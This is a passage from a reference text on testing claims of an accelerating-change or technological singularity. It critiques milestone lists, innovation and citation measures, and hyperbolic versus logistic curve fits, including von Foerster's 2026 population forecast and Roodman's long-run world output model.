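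A watcher could test the defence fairly by collecting histories of the world written in several different centuries. If the formula is right, a list made in 1800 should show milestones about 115 years apart, with no rush of them just before 1800. If the shape comes from memory, the gaps in each old list should shrink towards the year in which its author wrote. Future milestones provide a weaker test, because the lists have no rule for what counts as one. After Modis's last entry, the internet and the human genome in about 1995, the formula predicts further milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. A believer could count the breakthrough in neural networks as the first of these, while a doubter could say that none of the three occurred.

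Some scholars who make and use these lists do not expect an explosion. Korotayev thinks the date marks an inflexion point. He republished the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025), and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) also uses Panov's list. Modis told the science writer Robert Adler that the rate of change was at its peak and that as much change lay ahead as behind.

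### Smart's shrinking periods

Smart's Stanford talk included a table of technological periods from 1390 to 2060, which Chou copied into his notes. The first period, the "Final Pre-Scientific Revolution", lasts 110 years. Each period after it is 10 years shorter than the one before, until they reach 10 years. A second 10-year period then leads to the technological singularity.

Historians disagree by decades about when the Industrial Revolution began, so measured intervals would be irregular. Eleven periods in a row that shorten by exactly ten years are a sign that the dates were chosen to fit the pattern. Some of the events also fall outside their periods. Nicole Oresme, the scholar who represents the period from 1390 to 1500, died in 1382. Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687 but represents the period from 1690 to 1770. James Watt's steam engine, dated 1769, belongs to a period that starts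 in 1770. The repeated ten-year period at the end is another sign of this fitting, because one more step of the pattern would have given a period of zero length and put the singularity in 2050, whereas Smart's date was 2060.

Three of the twelve periods had not begun when Smart spoke, so they are forecasts, although the table presents them like the history. The table cannot be evidence that periods are getting shorter, because Smart made them shorter himself. It is harmless as a way to help an audience remember a story, and he did call his account of the last cycles a "caricature".

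### Energy and computing power

A physical quantity removes the need to decide which events are important. Chaisson (2012) uses energy rate density, the amount of energy that flows through each gram of a system every second, to compare the complexity of stars, living things, societies and machines. Smart showed a set of Chaisson's values, in ergs per second per gram:

| System | Energy rate density |
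|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.5 |
| Stars | 2 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Animals | 20,000 |
| Human brains | 150,000 |
| Human culture | 500,000 |
| Jet engines | 100,000,000 |
| Pentium chips | 100,000,000,000 |

The unit is excellent because grams and seconds stay the same over geological time, and anyone with the right instruments can repeat the measurement. The values also rise in roughly the order in which the systems appeared.

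It is hard to decide what to weigh. By these figures, a Pentium chip has more than half a million times the energy rate density of a brain. But a desktop computer that weighs 10 kilograms and uses 100 watts has an energy rate density of 100,000, a little below a brain's. Whether machines overtook people long ago or are still behind depends on whether we weigh the chip or the whole computer. Chaisson himself describes brains, society and technical devices as numerically comparable.

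Energy rate density also seems a poor way to find out whether machines are getting better at thinking, which is what the singularity is about. A 1,000-watt toaster that weighs 1.5 kilograms scores over forty times as high as a human brain. A new chip that did the same work as an old one with half the energy and the same mass would score half as high, although most people would call it progress. The measure may still be a reasonable way to compare stars with plants.

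Computing speed per dollar is closer to the claim, since the argument for an intelligence explosion is about computers. Yet ITIF (2013), a technology policy think tank in Washington, points out that extra processing power can add little economic value or an enormous amount, and that it has little direct connection with productivity for products such as cars. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, suggested tracking many capabilities separately, including transport speed, data link capacity and the cost of computation. He said some of these had grown exponentially and some had not. A watcher who wants to know what machines can do, rather than how fast they calculate, needs tests of AI systems, which have their own problems with units of measurement and maximum scores.

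### Innovations per person

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, counted events and reached the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) took 7,198 developments since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided each year's count by world population. His fitted curve peaked in 1873 and fell throughout the twentieth century. He estimated that humanity had reached 85 per cent of an economic limit to technology and would reach 95 per cent in 2038.

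Huebner admitted that the choice of events was subjective, but argued that a list is still useful if its authors apply the same standard throughout. His list is better than a list of 27 milestones because somebody else compiled it for another purpose, and it is large enough that a few odd choices make no difference. According to Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, Kurzweil dismissed it as arbitrary, but that objection is hard for him to make because his own chart uses far fewer events. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. Since independent lists can be found that agree on a slowdown and others that agree on an acceleration, agreement between lists is weak support for either.

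Much of the decline in innovation that Huebner reports comes from dividing by population. Adler gives Huebner's rate for the early 2000s as seven developments a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. The world had about 550 million people in 1600 and over six billion in 2000, so that rate means about four developments a year in 1600 and about 43 in 2000, roughly eleven times as many. Someone asking whether the world is changing faster wants the yearly total, and Huebner writes that this was higher in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

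Population is a better denominator for measuring how hard new ideas are to find, though still a crude one. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, objected that the people who produce innovations have become a smaller share of the world's population. Rapid population growth in poor countries could lower the number of innovations per person even if every inventor remained as productive as before. Economists who study research productivity avoid this problem by dividing by the number of researchers.

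Huebner had foreseen part of the problem and added a second series, patents granted to US residents divided by the US population, which peaked in 1916. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, noted that this series had halved by 1985 but climbed back to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999. Smart, using newer figures from different official tables, found patents per head at 95 per cent of their peak. A reader quoted this passage from his review on the forum MetaFilter, below a post by stbalbach (2005), *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*. Patent law also changed a good deal over the period, so patents from 1916 and 1999 are not quite comparable.

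Smart's main reply was that innovation had moved "under the hood". The design, supply chain and manufacture of a modern car involve an enormous amount of computation, and nobody records each step as an invention. Huebner answered that anything historians of technology do not notice is probably minor. Neither reply is satisfactory. Huebner judges importance by what historians notice, though they may take decades to see what mattered. Smart may well be right about the car, but unless he says how to detect hidden progress, he can use it to explain away any disappointing series. He conceded that "we're not measuring that very well". One way to measure it would be to record how many engineer-hours it takes to design a car of a given safety and fuel economy.

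Huebner's result is also weaker evidence against the singularity than it first appears. He offered a second explanation for the decline, that people were reaching the limits of the human brain, and named artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate again. If he was right about the brain's limits, we would expect a long decline in human innovation whether or not machines later took over the work.

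### Disruptive papers and patents

Citations offer a way to judge importance without asking a historian. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) scores each work by how later authors cite it. A work scores close to 1 if they cite it but ignore the earlier work it built on, which means it has displaced its predecessors. It scores close to −1 if they cite it together with its predecessors, which means it has consolidated existing knowledge. Across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, the average score fell steeply. For papers, it fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field between 1945 and 2010.

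The index satisfies the third condition, since anyone with the database can repeat the calculation, but the records turned out to be flawed. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) reports that many entries had no references. A paper entered this way appears to have no predecessors for later papers to cite, so it automatically scores 1 if it is cited. Most of the original documents did have references that the database had failed to capture, and these gaps became less common over time.

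Suppose, for example, that ordinary papers average zero and records without references score 1. If 10 per cent of old records lack references but only 1 per cent of recent ones do, the average falls by 90 per cent, from 0.1 to 0.01, even though science has not changed. Holst and colleagues concluded that missing references accounted for the reported decline. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a substantial decline remains after they remove the faulty records. Whichever side is right about the remaining decline, the size originally reported is unusable.

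Even with a perfect database, we would still have to work out what the average means. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive works per year had stayed fairly stable while the total number of works grew. As with Huebner's inventions, the average can fall while the supply of what people care about stays steady.

### Personal impressions

Nordmann, the philosopher who accused believers of forgetting to doubt, was born in 1956 and wrote that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents. His grandmother lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. He mentioned mainly information technology and the birth-control pill for his own lifetime.

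His comparison is a useful correction to the assumption that everyone can feel change speeding up, but it fails every condition for a measurement except perhaps the last. He chose the events after forming a view, and someone else can choose others. One reader started his own list because he shared Nordmann's impression, but changed his mind as it grew to include medical scanners, mobile phones, satellite navigation and dozens of other things.

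Nordmann gave one figure that others can check, an 80 per cent fall in child mortality in industrialised countries during his grandmother's life. Child mortality is a good measure of human welfare, but it cannot fall below zero. A fall from 150 deaths per thousand children to 30 would save 120 lives per thousand, while a second 80 per cent fall, to 6, would save only 24. Medicine could improve just as fast in percentage terms and still seem to have slowed down, because so few deaths were left to prevent. Counting lives saved therefore tends to show a slowdown as the number of deaths shrinks, whereas a log-log chart of milestones tends to show acceleration whatever happened.

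### A checklist for choosing a measure

Before plotting anything, a watcher can put these questions to a proposed measure:

1. **Who chose it, and when?** Write down the series, the source and the edition before seeing the curve. Report every series examined, including the dull ones.
2. **Could a stranger reproduce the count?** Give two people the same rules and compare their totals for the same decade.
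3. **Has the unit changed?** Look for new patent laws, missing records, and recent events that are smaller than old ones with the same label.
4. **What happens without the denominator?** Plot the total and the rate per person separately, and say which one the claim is about.
5. **Would an earlier observer have seen the same thing?** Redraw the chart using only what people knew in 1900 or 1950. If the turning point moves with the date of the chart, discard it.
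6. **Does the measure have a floor or a ceiling?** If it does, work out how much room is left before treating a slowdown as news.
7. **What would the other side accept?** Ask a believer and a doubter, in advance, which result would count against them. If neither can name one, choose another measure.

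## Telling exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth apart

After choosing a measure, a watcher needs to find out which of the three curves it follows. One equation produces both exponential and hyperbolic growth, and a small change to it produces logistic (S-shaped) growth.

### One equation, three outcomes

Let x be the quantity and dx/dt the amount it gains per year. Suppose that

> dx/dt = g·x^φ

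where g is a positive constant and φ (phi) describes how strongly the size of the quantity affects its growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, g·x^(φ−1). Everything depends on whether φ is below, at or above 1.

If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as x rises. With φ = 0.5 and x starting at 1, the solution is x = (1 + gt/2)². The quantity grows forever, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If φ equals 1, the growth rate is always g, so growth is exponential.

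If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with x. The case φ = 2 is easy to solve by following 1/x instead of x. When dx/dt = g·x², 1/x falls by the same amount, g, every year. So

> 1/x = 1/x₀ − g·t, and therefore x = 1 ÷ (1/x₀ − g·t)

where x₀ is the starting value. When 1/x reaches zero, x is infinite, and this happens at t = 1/(g·x₀). If x starts at 1 and g is 1/80, the date is year 80, as in the hyperbolic example at the start of this reference. Each doubling of x halves 1/x. Since 1/x falls at a steady pace, and each halving covers half the distance of the one before, each doubling takes half as long.

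Any φ above 1, even 1.1, leads to infinity at a finite date. With φ at 1.1, and the same g and the same start, that date is year 800. Each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, so a growth rate of 2 per cent would rise only to 2.14 per cent over one doubling. Few real series are accurate enough to show such a small rise.

Sandberg gives an even subtler example from the roboticist Hans Moravec. If the growth rate of x is 1 + log x, x grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite, whereas a growth rate of 1 + (log x)² makes x infinite at a finite date. A short, noisy record isn't enough to distinguish these two formulas, so data can show that growth rates have risen with size but not that x would ever become infinite.

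Some economists have tried to settle the question by argument. Sandberg describes a paper on the growth of knowledge that accepted only φ = 1, because a higher value implies infinite knowledge in the future and a lower one implies zero knowledge at a finite date in the past. He replies that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. For example, a hyperbola can describe growth accurately for two centuries even if it fails in the third.

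### Why a ceiling is hard to see

The logistic equation adds a brake:

> dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

Here K is the ceiling and r is the percentage growth rate when x is very small. The percentage growth rate, r·(1 − x/K), falls linearly with x, from r to zero at the ceiling. The yearly gain is largest at the inflexion point, where x is half of K.

A pure exponential that starts at the same very low level as this logistic curve, with the same r, gradually rises above it. When the logistic curve has reached a given fraction of its ceiling, it lies below the exponential by that same fraction. With a ceiling of 100, the logistic stands at 10 when the exponential stands at 11.1, so it is 10 per cent lower. If measurements are accurate only to within 10 per cent, nobody can detect the ceiling yet. From that point, a quantity that doubled every ten years at first would need about 32 more years to reach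 half its ceiling.

Doubters face the same problem when they fit a logistic curve to early data. The fit gives a value for the ceiling, but very different ceilings fit the data almost equally well.

### How to compare the curves

A sensible start is to plot the growth rate against the level. Exponential growth gives a flat line, hyperbolic growth with φ = 2 gives a rising straight line, and logistic growth gives a falling one. In the Princeton CITP post where he doubted a literal singularity, Felten wrote that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. Christiano replied below the post that world population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, then at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent.

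We can check this with the dates when world population reached each billion, from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The last row uses the UN's date for 8 billion, 15 November 2022, from DataReportal's *Digital 2026*.

| Rise in world population | Years it took | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 billion | about 1,600 | 0.04% |
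| 0.6 to 1 billion | 204 | 0.25% |
| 1 to 2 billion | 123 | 0.57% |
| 2 to 3 billion | 33 | 1.2% |
| 3 to 4 billion | 14 | 2.1% |
| 4 to 5 billion | 13 | 1.7% |
| 5 to 6 billion | 12 | 1.5% |
| 6 to 8 billion | 23 | 1.3% |

Christiano was right about most of history. The percentage growth rate rose with world population until there were between 3 and 4 billion people, and then the rate fell. The slowdown didn't show in the time taken to add each billion, which kept shrinking, from 14 years for the fourth billion to 13 for the fifth and 12 for the sixth.

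Growth rates magnify errors, however. If two estimates ten years apart are each wrong by 5 per cent in opposite directions, the growth rate between them is wrong by about one percentage point. So it is also worth fitting curves to the levels themselves, and fitting all the rivals to the same data. A hyperbola fitted on its own will find a date in almost any series that curves upwards. Take a plain exponential that doubles every three years, with values of 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 3 and 6. The hyperbola

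> x = 36 ÷ (12 − t) − 2

passes exactly through all three points and reaches infinity in year 12. If the observer waits three years and uses the values 2, 4 and 8, the date moves to year 15. The exponential never had a date, and the fit keeps supplying a new one.

A curve with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, will usually fit better whether or not it is true, so a fair comparison penalises them. One common score is the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

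> AIC = n × ln(average squared error) + 2 × number of parameters

where n is the number of data points and the lower score wins. With 30 points, an extra parameter must cut the average squared error by more than about 6 per cent to be worth having.

Penalizing curves for extra parameters discourages needless complexity, but the wrong curve can still score best. A harder test is to set aside the most recent data, fit each curve to the rest and see which one best forecasts the data set aside. Anyone who quotes a date from the fit should give the range of dates that fit nearly as well, and check how far that range moves when a few points are added or removed.

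### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast has just reached its date. Human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, wrote Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. Their reasoning started from fruit flies in milk bottles, which compete for food and so follow a logistic curve. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature and might grow faster. The authors let the growth rate rise with a power of the population and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. In the notation above, they found φ of about 2.01. Their formula was

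> population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.990

The typical error was about 7 per cent. Under this formula the doubling time is always about half the time that remains, so 34 years in 1960 and five and a half in 2016. (The paper prints a factor of 0.445, but its own general equation gives 0.503.)

The decimal 2026.87 does fall on 13 November. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, also attributed the exact day to von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Cohen called the exact day a joke and pointed to the margin of error in von Foerster's paper, which was five and a half years either way.

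| Date | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

The real figure for 2000 comes from GeoRank and the one for 2026 from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), both based on UN estimates. The 2020 figure is worked back from the date the UN gives for the population reaching 8 billion. The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the true date were five and a half years later and nothing else in the formula changed, the formula would predict about 33 billion people now.

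For more than thirty years, though, the forecast looked excellent. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The title was true of the total population, which had reached 5 billion when the formula gave 4.7 billion.

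But the growth rate had already peaked in 1963, at over 2 per cent a year (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*), three years after the paper came out. Between 1974 and 1987 population grew by 1.7 per cent a year, while the formula required over 2.1 per cent. The total stayed ahead of the forecast only because it started ahead, at 4 billion against 3.5 billion. A watcher who plotted growth rates could have seen the failure in the 1980s, several years before it showed in the totals.

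### Why the fit failed

Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is right about the equation but unfair to the paper, in which von Foerster and colleagues argued that society should control its numbers with a "peoplo-stat" and calculated that this meant cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. No peoplo-stat was introduced, but according to Mapping Ignorance the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect the population to become infinite. In November 2026 the complexity researcher Luis Rocha called the paper tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*.

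So the forecast was conditional in Popper's sense, and its condition turned out to be false. The authors therefore don't deserve ridicule, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to predict the future with a hyperbola, because nothing in the fit showed that the condition was about to fail.

The proposed mechanism helps explain why hyperbolic population growth ended. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes a model by Korotayev and colleagues with two equations. In one, population grows towards the number that current technology can support. In the other, technology improves faster when there are more people to invent things and more technology to build on. Together they produce a hyperbola that accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. After that, technology kept improving, but greater wealth no longer led people to have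 more surviving children. Growth of this kind depends on every link in the feedback loop, and a close fit to past data does not show which link might fail.

Heylighen suggests that hyperbolic growth has moved from the number of people to "human potential", meaning their health, education and wealth. He admits that this is hard to quantify, but says that productivity figures could test it. Until someone settles on a measure, the suggestion is mainly a way to keep the hyperbolic model despite the data that contradicted it.

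Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years, since they had to extend their evidence by only 4 per cent. But that 4 per cent refers to time, and over that time they were extending population from 3 billion to infinity. All these margins also assume that the hyperbola is the right curve, so they leave out the error that mattered, which was the choice of curve.

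Other curves also fit the population data. Bystroff (2021), in *Footprints to singularity*, fitted the population of the second millennium up to 1970 with a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially but which never reaches infinity. A blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, lets readers adjust von Foerster's formula, and notes that changing the exponent to 1.17 moves doomsday to around 2100 and still fits reasonably well. The early data don't help much in choosing between these curves. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people in the year 0, whereas Johansen and Sornette use an estimate of 300 million.

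### A singularity as a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette knew in 2001 that population growth was slowing, and still defended the idea of a singularity. They fitted population, and separately world output and share prices, with curves that become infinite at a finite date, and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years. In their view the infinity is a mathematical idealisation. Real singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and friction and the limited size of any real system round them off. Their example is a coin spinning down on a table. It wobbles faster and faster, and a simple equation makes the speed infinite at a definite moment, but a real coin stops. They took the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as a sign that humanity was already entering the transition.

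This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a hyperbolic fit only because infinity is impossible. Population growth did break from its hyperbola, some sixty years before von Foerster's date. But the fit gives only the latest date by which the break must come. It doesn't show how much earlier the break will be, or whether growth will then jump, level off or collapse. The coin, for example, ends up lying still. The reply also can't count as evidence for a technological singularity if a slowdown and a further speed-up would both confirm it. Anyone who uses it needs to name the new regime and say what the data will look like once it arrives.

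Their date is also less certain than "2052 ± 10" suggests. They report that many different curves fit the data almost equally well. A simple power-law fit to population put the singularity in 2078. When they added waves that come faster as the date approaches, which takes three more parameters, the best fit moved to 2056, with a second solution in 2079. They then refitted eight versions of the population data with a few points added or removed. Seven gave similar dates, and the range of ten years either way comes from those seven. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a significantly different result. It was the closest to an out-of-sample test because it left out the most recent decades.

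A penalty for extra parameters would not have ruled out the waves. Johansen and Sornette say that the waves reduced the typical error about fourfold. With 15 data points, for example, this would improve the AIC by about 42, before a penalty of only 6 for the three extra parameters. Later data provide a stricter test. The same kind of curve, fitted to two centuries of the Dow Jones share index, predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but it ended 2020 at about 30,600.

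### Fitting curves to AI

Researchers are now applying these equations to AI itself. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue that AI develops in a series of S-curves, with each wave of technology levelling off as a new one starts. They model their main data series, the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, as the sum of three logistic curves, each with its own ceiling, midpoint and speed. They place the midpoint of the third wave, deep learning, in 2024 and expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

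Their model of three S-curves has an AIC of 168.6, far better than a single logistic at 371 or an exponential at 444, and they treat this as a strong refutation of exponential growth. But they also tried a wavy power law of the kind Johansen and Sornette used, which reaches a singularity at a finite date, and it scored 168.9. The three-curve model has much smaller percentage errors, and it clearly does better when the count covers only academic systems. On the series that matters most, though, the AIC gives almost no reason to prefer a curve that levels off to one with a singularity.

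The forecast has other weaknesses. Each total in a cumulative series includes all the earlier ones, so errors carry over from year to year, which violates an assumption of the AIC formula. The data stop before the estimated midpoint, so the third wave's ceiling is inferred from a slowdown that had barely begun. The ceiling is about 79 systems for the first two waves together and 1,665 for the third. A forecaster who had correctly fitted the first two waves before deep learning would have underestimated the ceiling by a factor of about twenty.

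A count of famous systems is also a poor measure of what each system can do. The count could level off while the systems improved faster than ever. Sandberg argued in 2010 that historical curves can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, because fitting them assumes that the process is already under way. Jin and colleagues' model can still be checked, because its parameters imply about 96 new well-known systems in 2024 and about 65 in 2030.

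*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), by the software developer Cam Pedersen, looks for a singularity in five data series instead of one. It is half a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but its method is more revealing than many serious ones. The series are scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models; the amount of model-generated text a dollar buys; the time between major releases; the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot; and the yearly number of papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly in AI systems.

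Pedersen first fitted hyperbolas to all five series with a shared date. The best date was always the latest the search allowed, because a hyperbola with a very distant date is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. Pedersen then looked at each series separately for a date that fitted better than those on either side. Only the series of papers about emergence had one, in 2034. Without that series, the date went back to the latest allowed. Correcting three wrong MMLU scores didn't change the date. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them was accelerating.

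The finding about the papers is a useful warning against measuring AI by how much people talk about it, but the conclusion about the machines doesn't follow. Pedersen had taken the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they would have to flatten however fast the models improved. The Copilot series had only two points, and a hyperbola with two free parameters fits any two points perfectly.

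Even the one positive result is doubtful, because Pedersen compared the hyperbola only with a straight line. As the example of 1, 2 and 4 showed, fitting a hyperbola to ordinary exponential growth also produces a date. Repeating the fit every year would help to tell the two apart, because the date will stay near 2034 if the papers follow a hyperbola but move about a year later each year if their growth is exponential.

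## Testing for acceleration in long-run economic history

World output, the total value of the goods and services that people produce in a year, is a more natural test of whether the world as a whole is speeding up than counts of papers and famous AI systems, which are weak evidence. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* argues that smarter people or machines are more productive because they work faster and more efficiently, and that an improvement too local to affect the world total is not what people mean by a singularity. The test works the same way whether the extra intelligence comes from AI or from enhanced humans. Economists have estimated output and population back to a million BC, and several have used the figures to ask whether growth has been hyperbolic.

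### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, worked out the economics of the loop between population and technology that Korotayev later modelled. As Malthus thought, population rises until there is just enough for everyone to live on. But a larger population has more potential inventors, and an invention costs the same however many people use it, so technology improves faster for everyone.

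Let p be population and A the level of technology. The amount of land is fixed, so twice as many people produce less than twice as much food. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considered a generous estimate, then

> income per person = A ÷ p^(1/3)

Better technology raises income for a while, and population then grows until income falls back to subsistence. For that to happen, p^(1/3) must rise in proportion to A, so each 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

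> growth rate of technology = g × p
>
> growth rate of population = 3 × g × p

Here g is each person's research productivity. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, which produces the hyperbola that von Foerster had fitted without an economic theory.

Kremer tested this on population estimates from 1 million BC to 1990. Over 37 periods, the yearly growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth. When he gave longer periods more weight, that share fell to 62 per cent, but the estimated 0.52-point rise hardly changed. He also compared regions that had no contact with one another before about 1500. Inventions could not travel between them, so the larger regions, which started with more people, should have advanced faster, and they did. This comparison is useful because it doesn't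 depend on a trend over time, but it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

The relationship no longer holds. With 7.6 billion people in 2019, Kremer's line implies population growth of 4 per cent a year, but the actual rate was about 1 per cent. A fuller version of his model allows for this, because technology eventually improves faster than population can keep up, incomes rise, and richer parents have fewer children. But when Kremer wrote, population growth had been slowing since the 1960s, so he was explaining a slowdown that was already known rather than predicting it.

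### Hanson's growth modes

World output is a better series than population for testing acceleration because output kept growing as families became smaller. DeLong (1998) assembled estimates of world output going back a million years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, used a modified version of these estimates and found that three exponential modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fit the record well. In his model, growth speeds up only when a faster mode takes over. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

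The estimates in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) give doubling times that fit this pattern. Output doubled about every 200,000 years before 10,000 BC, about every 1,550 years from then until 1500, and once in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. Another hundredfold drop would shorten the doubling time to about ten weeks. Hanson's own figures "weakly" suggested to him that a mode with a doubling time of days might appear within the next century. The evidence is weak because three modes provide only two transitions from which to estimate the speed and timing of another.

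Growth across the sequence of modes need not be exponential, even though growth within each mode is. Roodman noted that extending the same reasoning past the next mode leads to a series of ever faster revolutions, and so also to a singularity.

### Roodman's random shocks

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to a single continuous process but added chance. In his model, the growth rate of output is proportional to output raised to a power B, with a random shock at every moment to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. B equals φ − 1, with φ as in the earlier growth equation, so growth is exponential when B is zero and hyperbolic when B is positive. A shock changes the size of the economy and therefore all its later growth. In one simulated history shown in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it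 still has not by AD 5000.

Fitting the model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 gives an estimate for B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. That margin assumes that the model has the right form.

Recent growth has been far slower than it should be if this date is right. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate equals 1 divided by B times the number of years left. In 2019, with 28 years left, output should have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year, and by 2026 it should be growing by 8.6 per cent. Actual growth averaged 3.6 per cent between 2010 and 2019 and has since been nearer 3 per cent.

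Roodman tested his own model for this kind of failure, more severely than most authors in this field test theirs. He fitted the model to the data before each date, simulated thousands of possible continuations, and checked where the real figure fell among them. If the model were right, the real figures would be scattered evenly across the percentiles. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, and all four figures since 1990 were low. So the model underestimates the industrial revolution and overestimates the growth of recent decades.

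### The figures before 1500

Economists estimate output in ancient times by multiplying estimates of population and income per person, of which income is the less certain. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplied 4 million people by $400 per person a year, which the economic historian Angus Maddison had taken as the subsistence level. Maddison estimated world income per person for AD 1, 1000 and 1500. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption makes income fall slightly after the Black Death, but historians think European incomes rose then.

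According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), DeLong instead measured how income and population growth moved together in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and used that relationship to estimate earlier incomes. Roodman doubted that a relationship from an age of rising living standards would hold when most people lived near subsistence, and Maddison's later estimates support that doubt. They show income falling slightly between AD 1 and 1000 and then rising by a quarter by 1500, whereas DeLong's method gives a large rise in the first period and a small one in the second.

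Population figures can also be unreliable. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the main source for both Kremer and Roodman, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Agreement between sources is weak evidence of accuracy, because scholars have often copied or adjusted one another's estimates. Roodman also found that the inputs to one published estimate of half a million early humans multiply to nearly 10 million.

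A short calculation shows how much this matters. The table uses Roodman's figures for world output, in billions of 1990 dollars. The growth rate for each period is

> (output at end ÷ output at start)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

| Period | Output at start | Output at end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 1.6 | 78.4 | 0.039% | 1,800 years |
| 1 to 1500 | 78.4 | 274 | 0.083% | 830 years |
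| 1500 to 1820 | 274 | 741 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1820 to 1913 | 741 | 2,767 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913 to 1950 | 2,767 | 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950 to 1970 | 5,318 | 13,751 | 4.9% | 15 years |
| 1970 to 2019 | 13,751 | 73,640 | 3.5% | 20 years |

The evidence for an old and steady acceleration depends heavily on one number, the population in AD 1. Growth appears to double after that date, long before the industrial revolution, if the population was 168 million, as Roodman assumes. But HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, gives an uncertainty of 75 per cent either way for AD 1. A population 75 per cent higher would be 294 million, close to the 300 million that Johansen and Sornette used. With income per person unchanged, output in AD 1 becomes 137, and the acceleration disappears, with growth of 0.045 per cent a year before that date and 0.046 per cent after it.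 If the population was 75 per cent lower, growth rises sevenfold, from 0.025 to 0.176 per cent.

The evidence for acceleration after 1500 is much stronger. Even if output in 1500 was 75 per cent higher than the table shows, growth over the next three centuries would still have been nearly three times the average of the previous eleven thousand years.

### One long acceleration or a few revolutions

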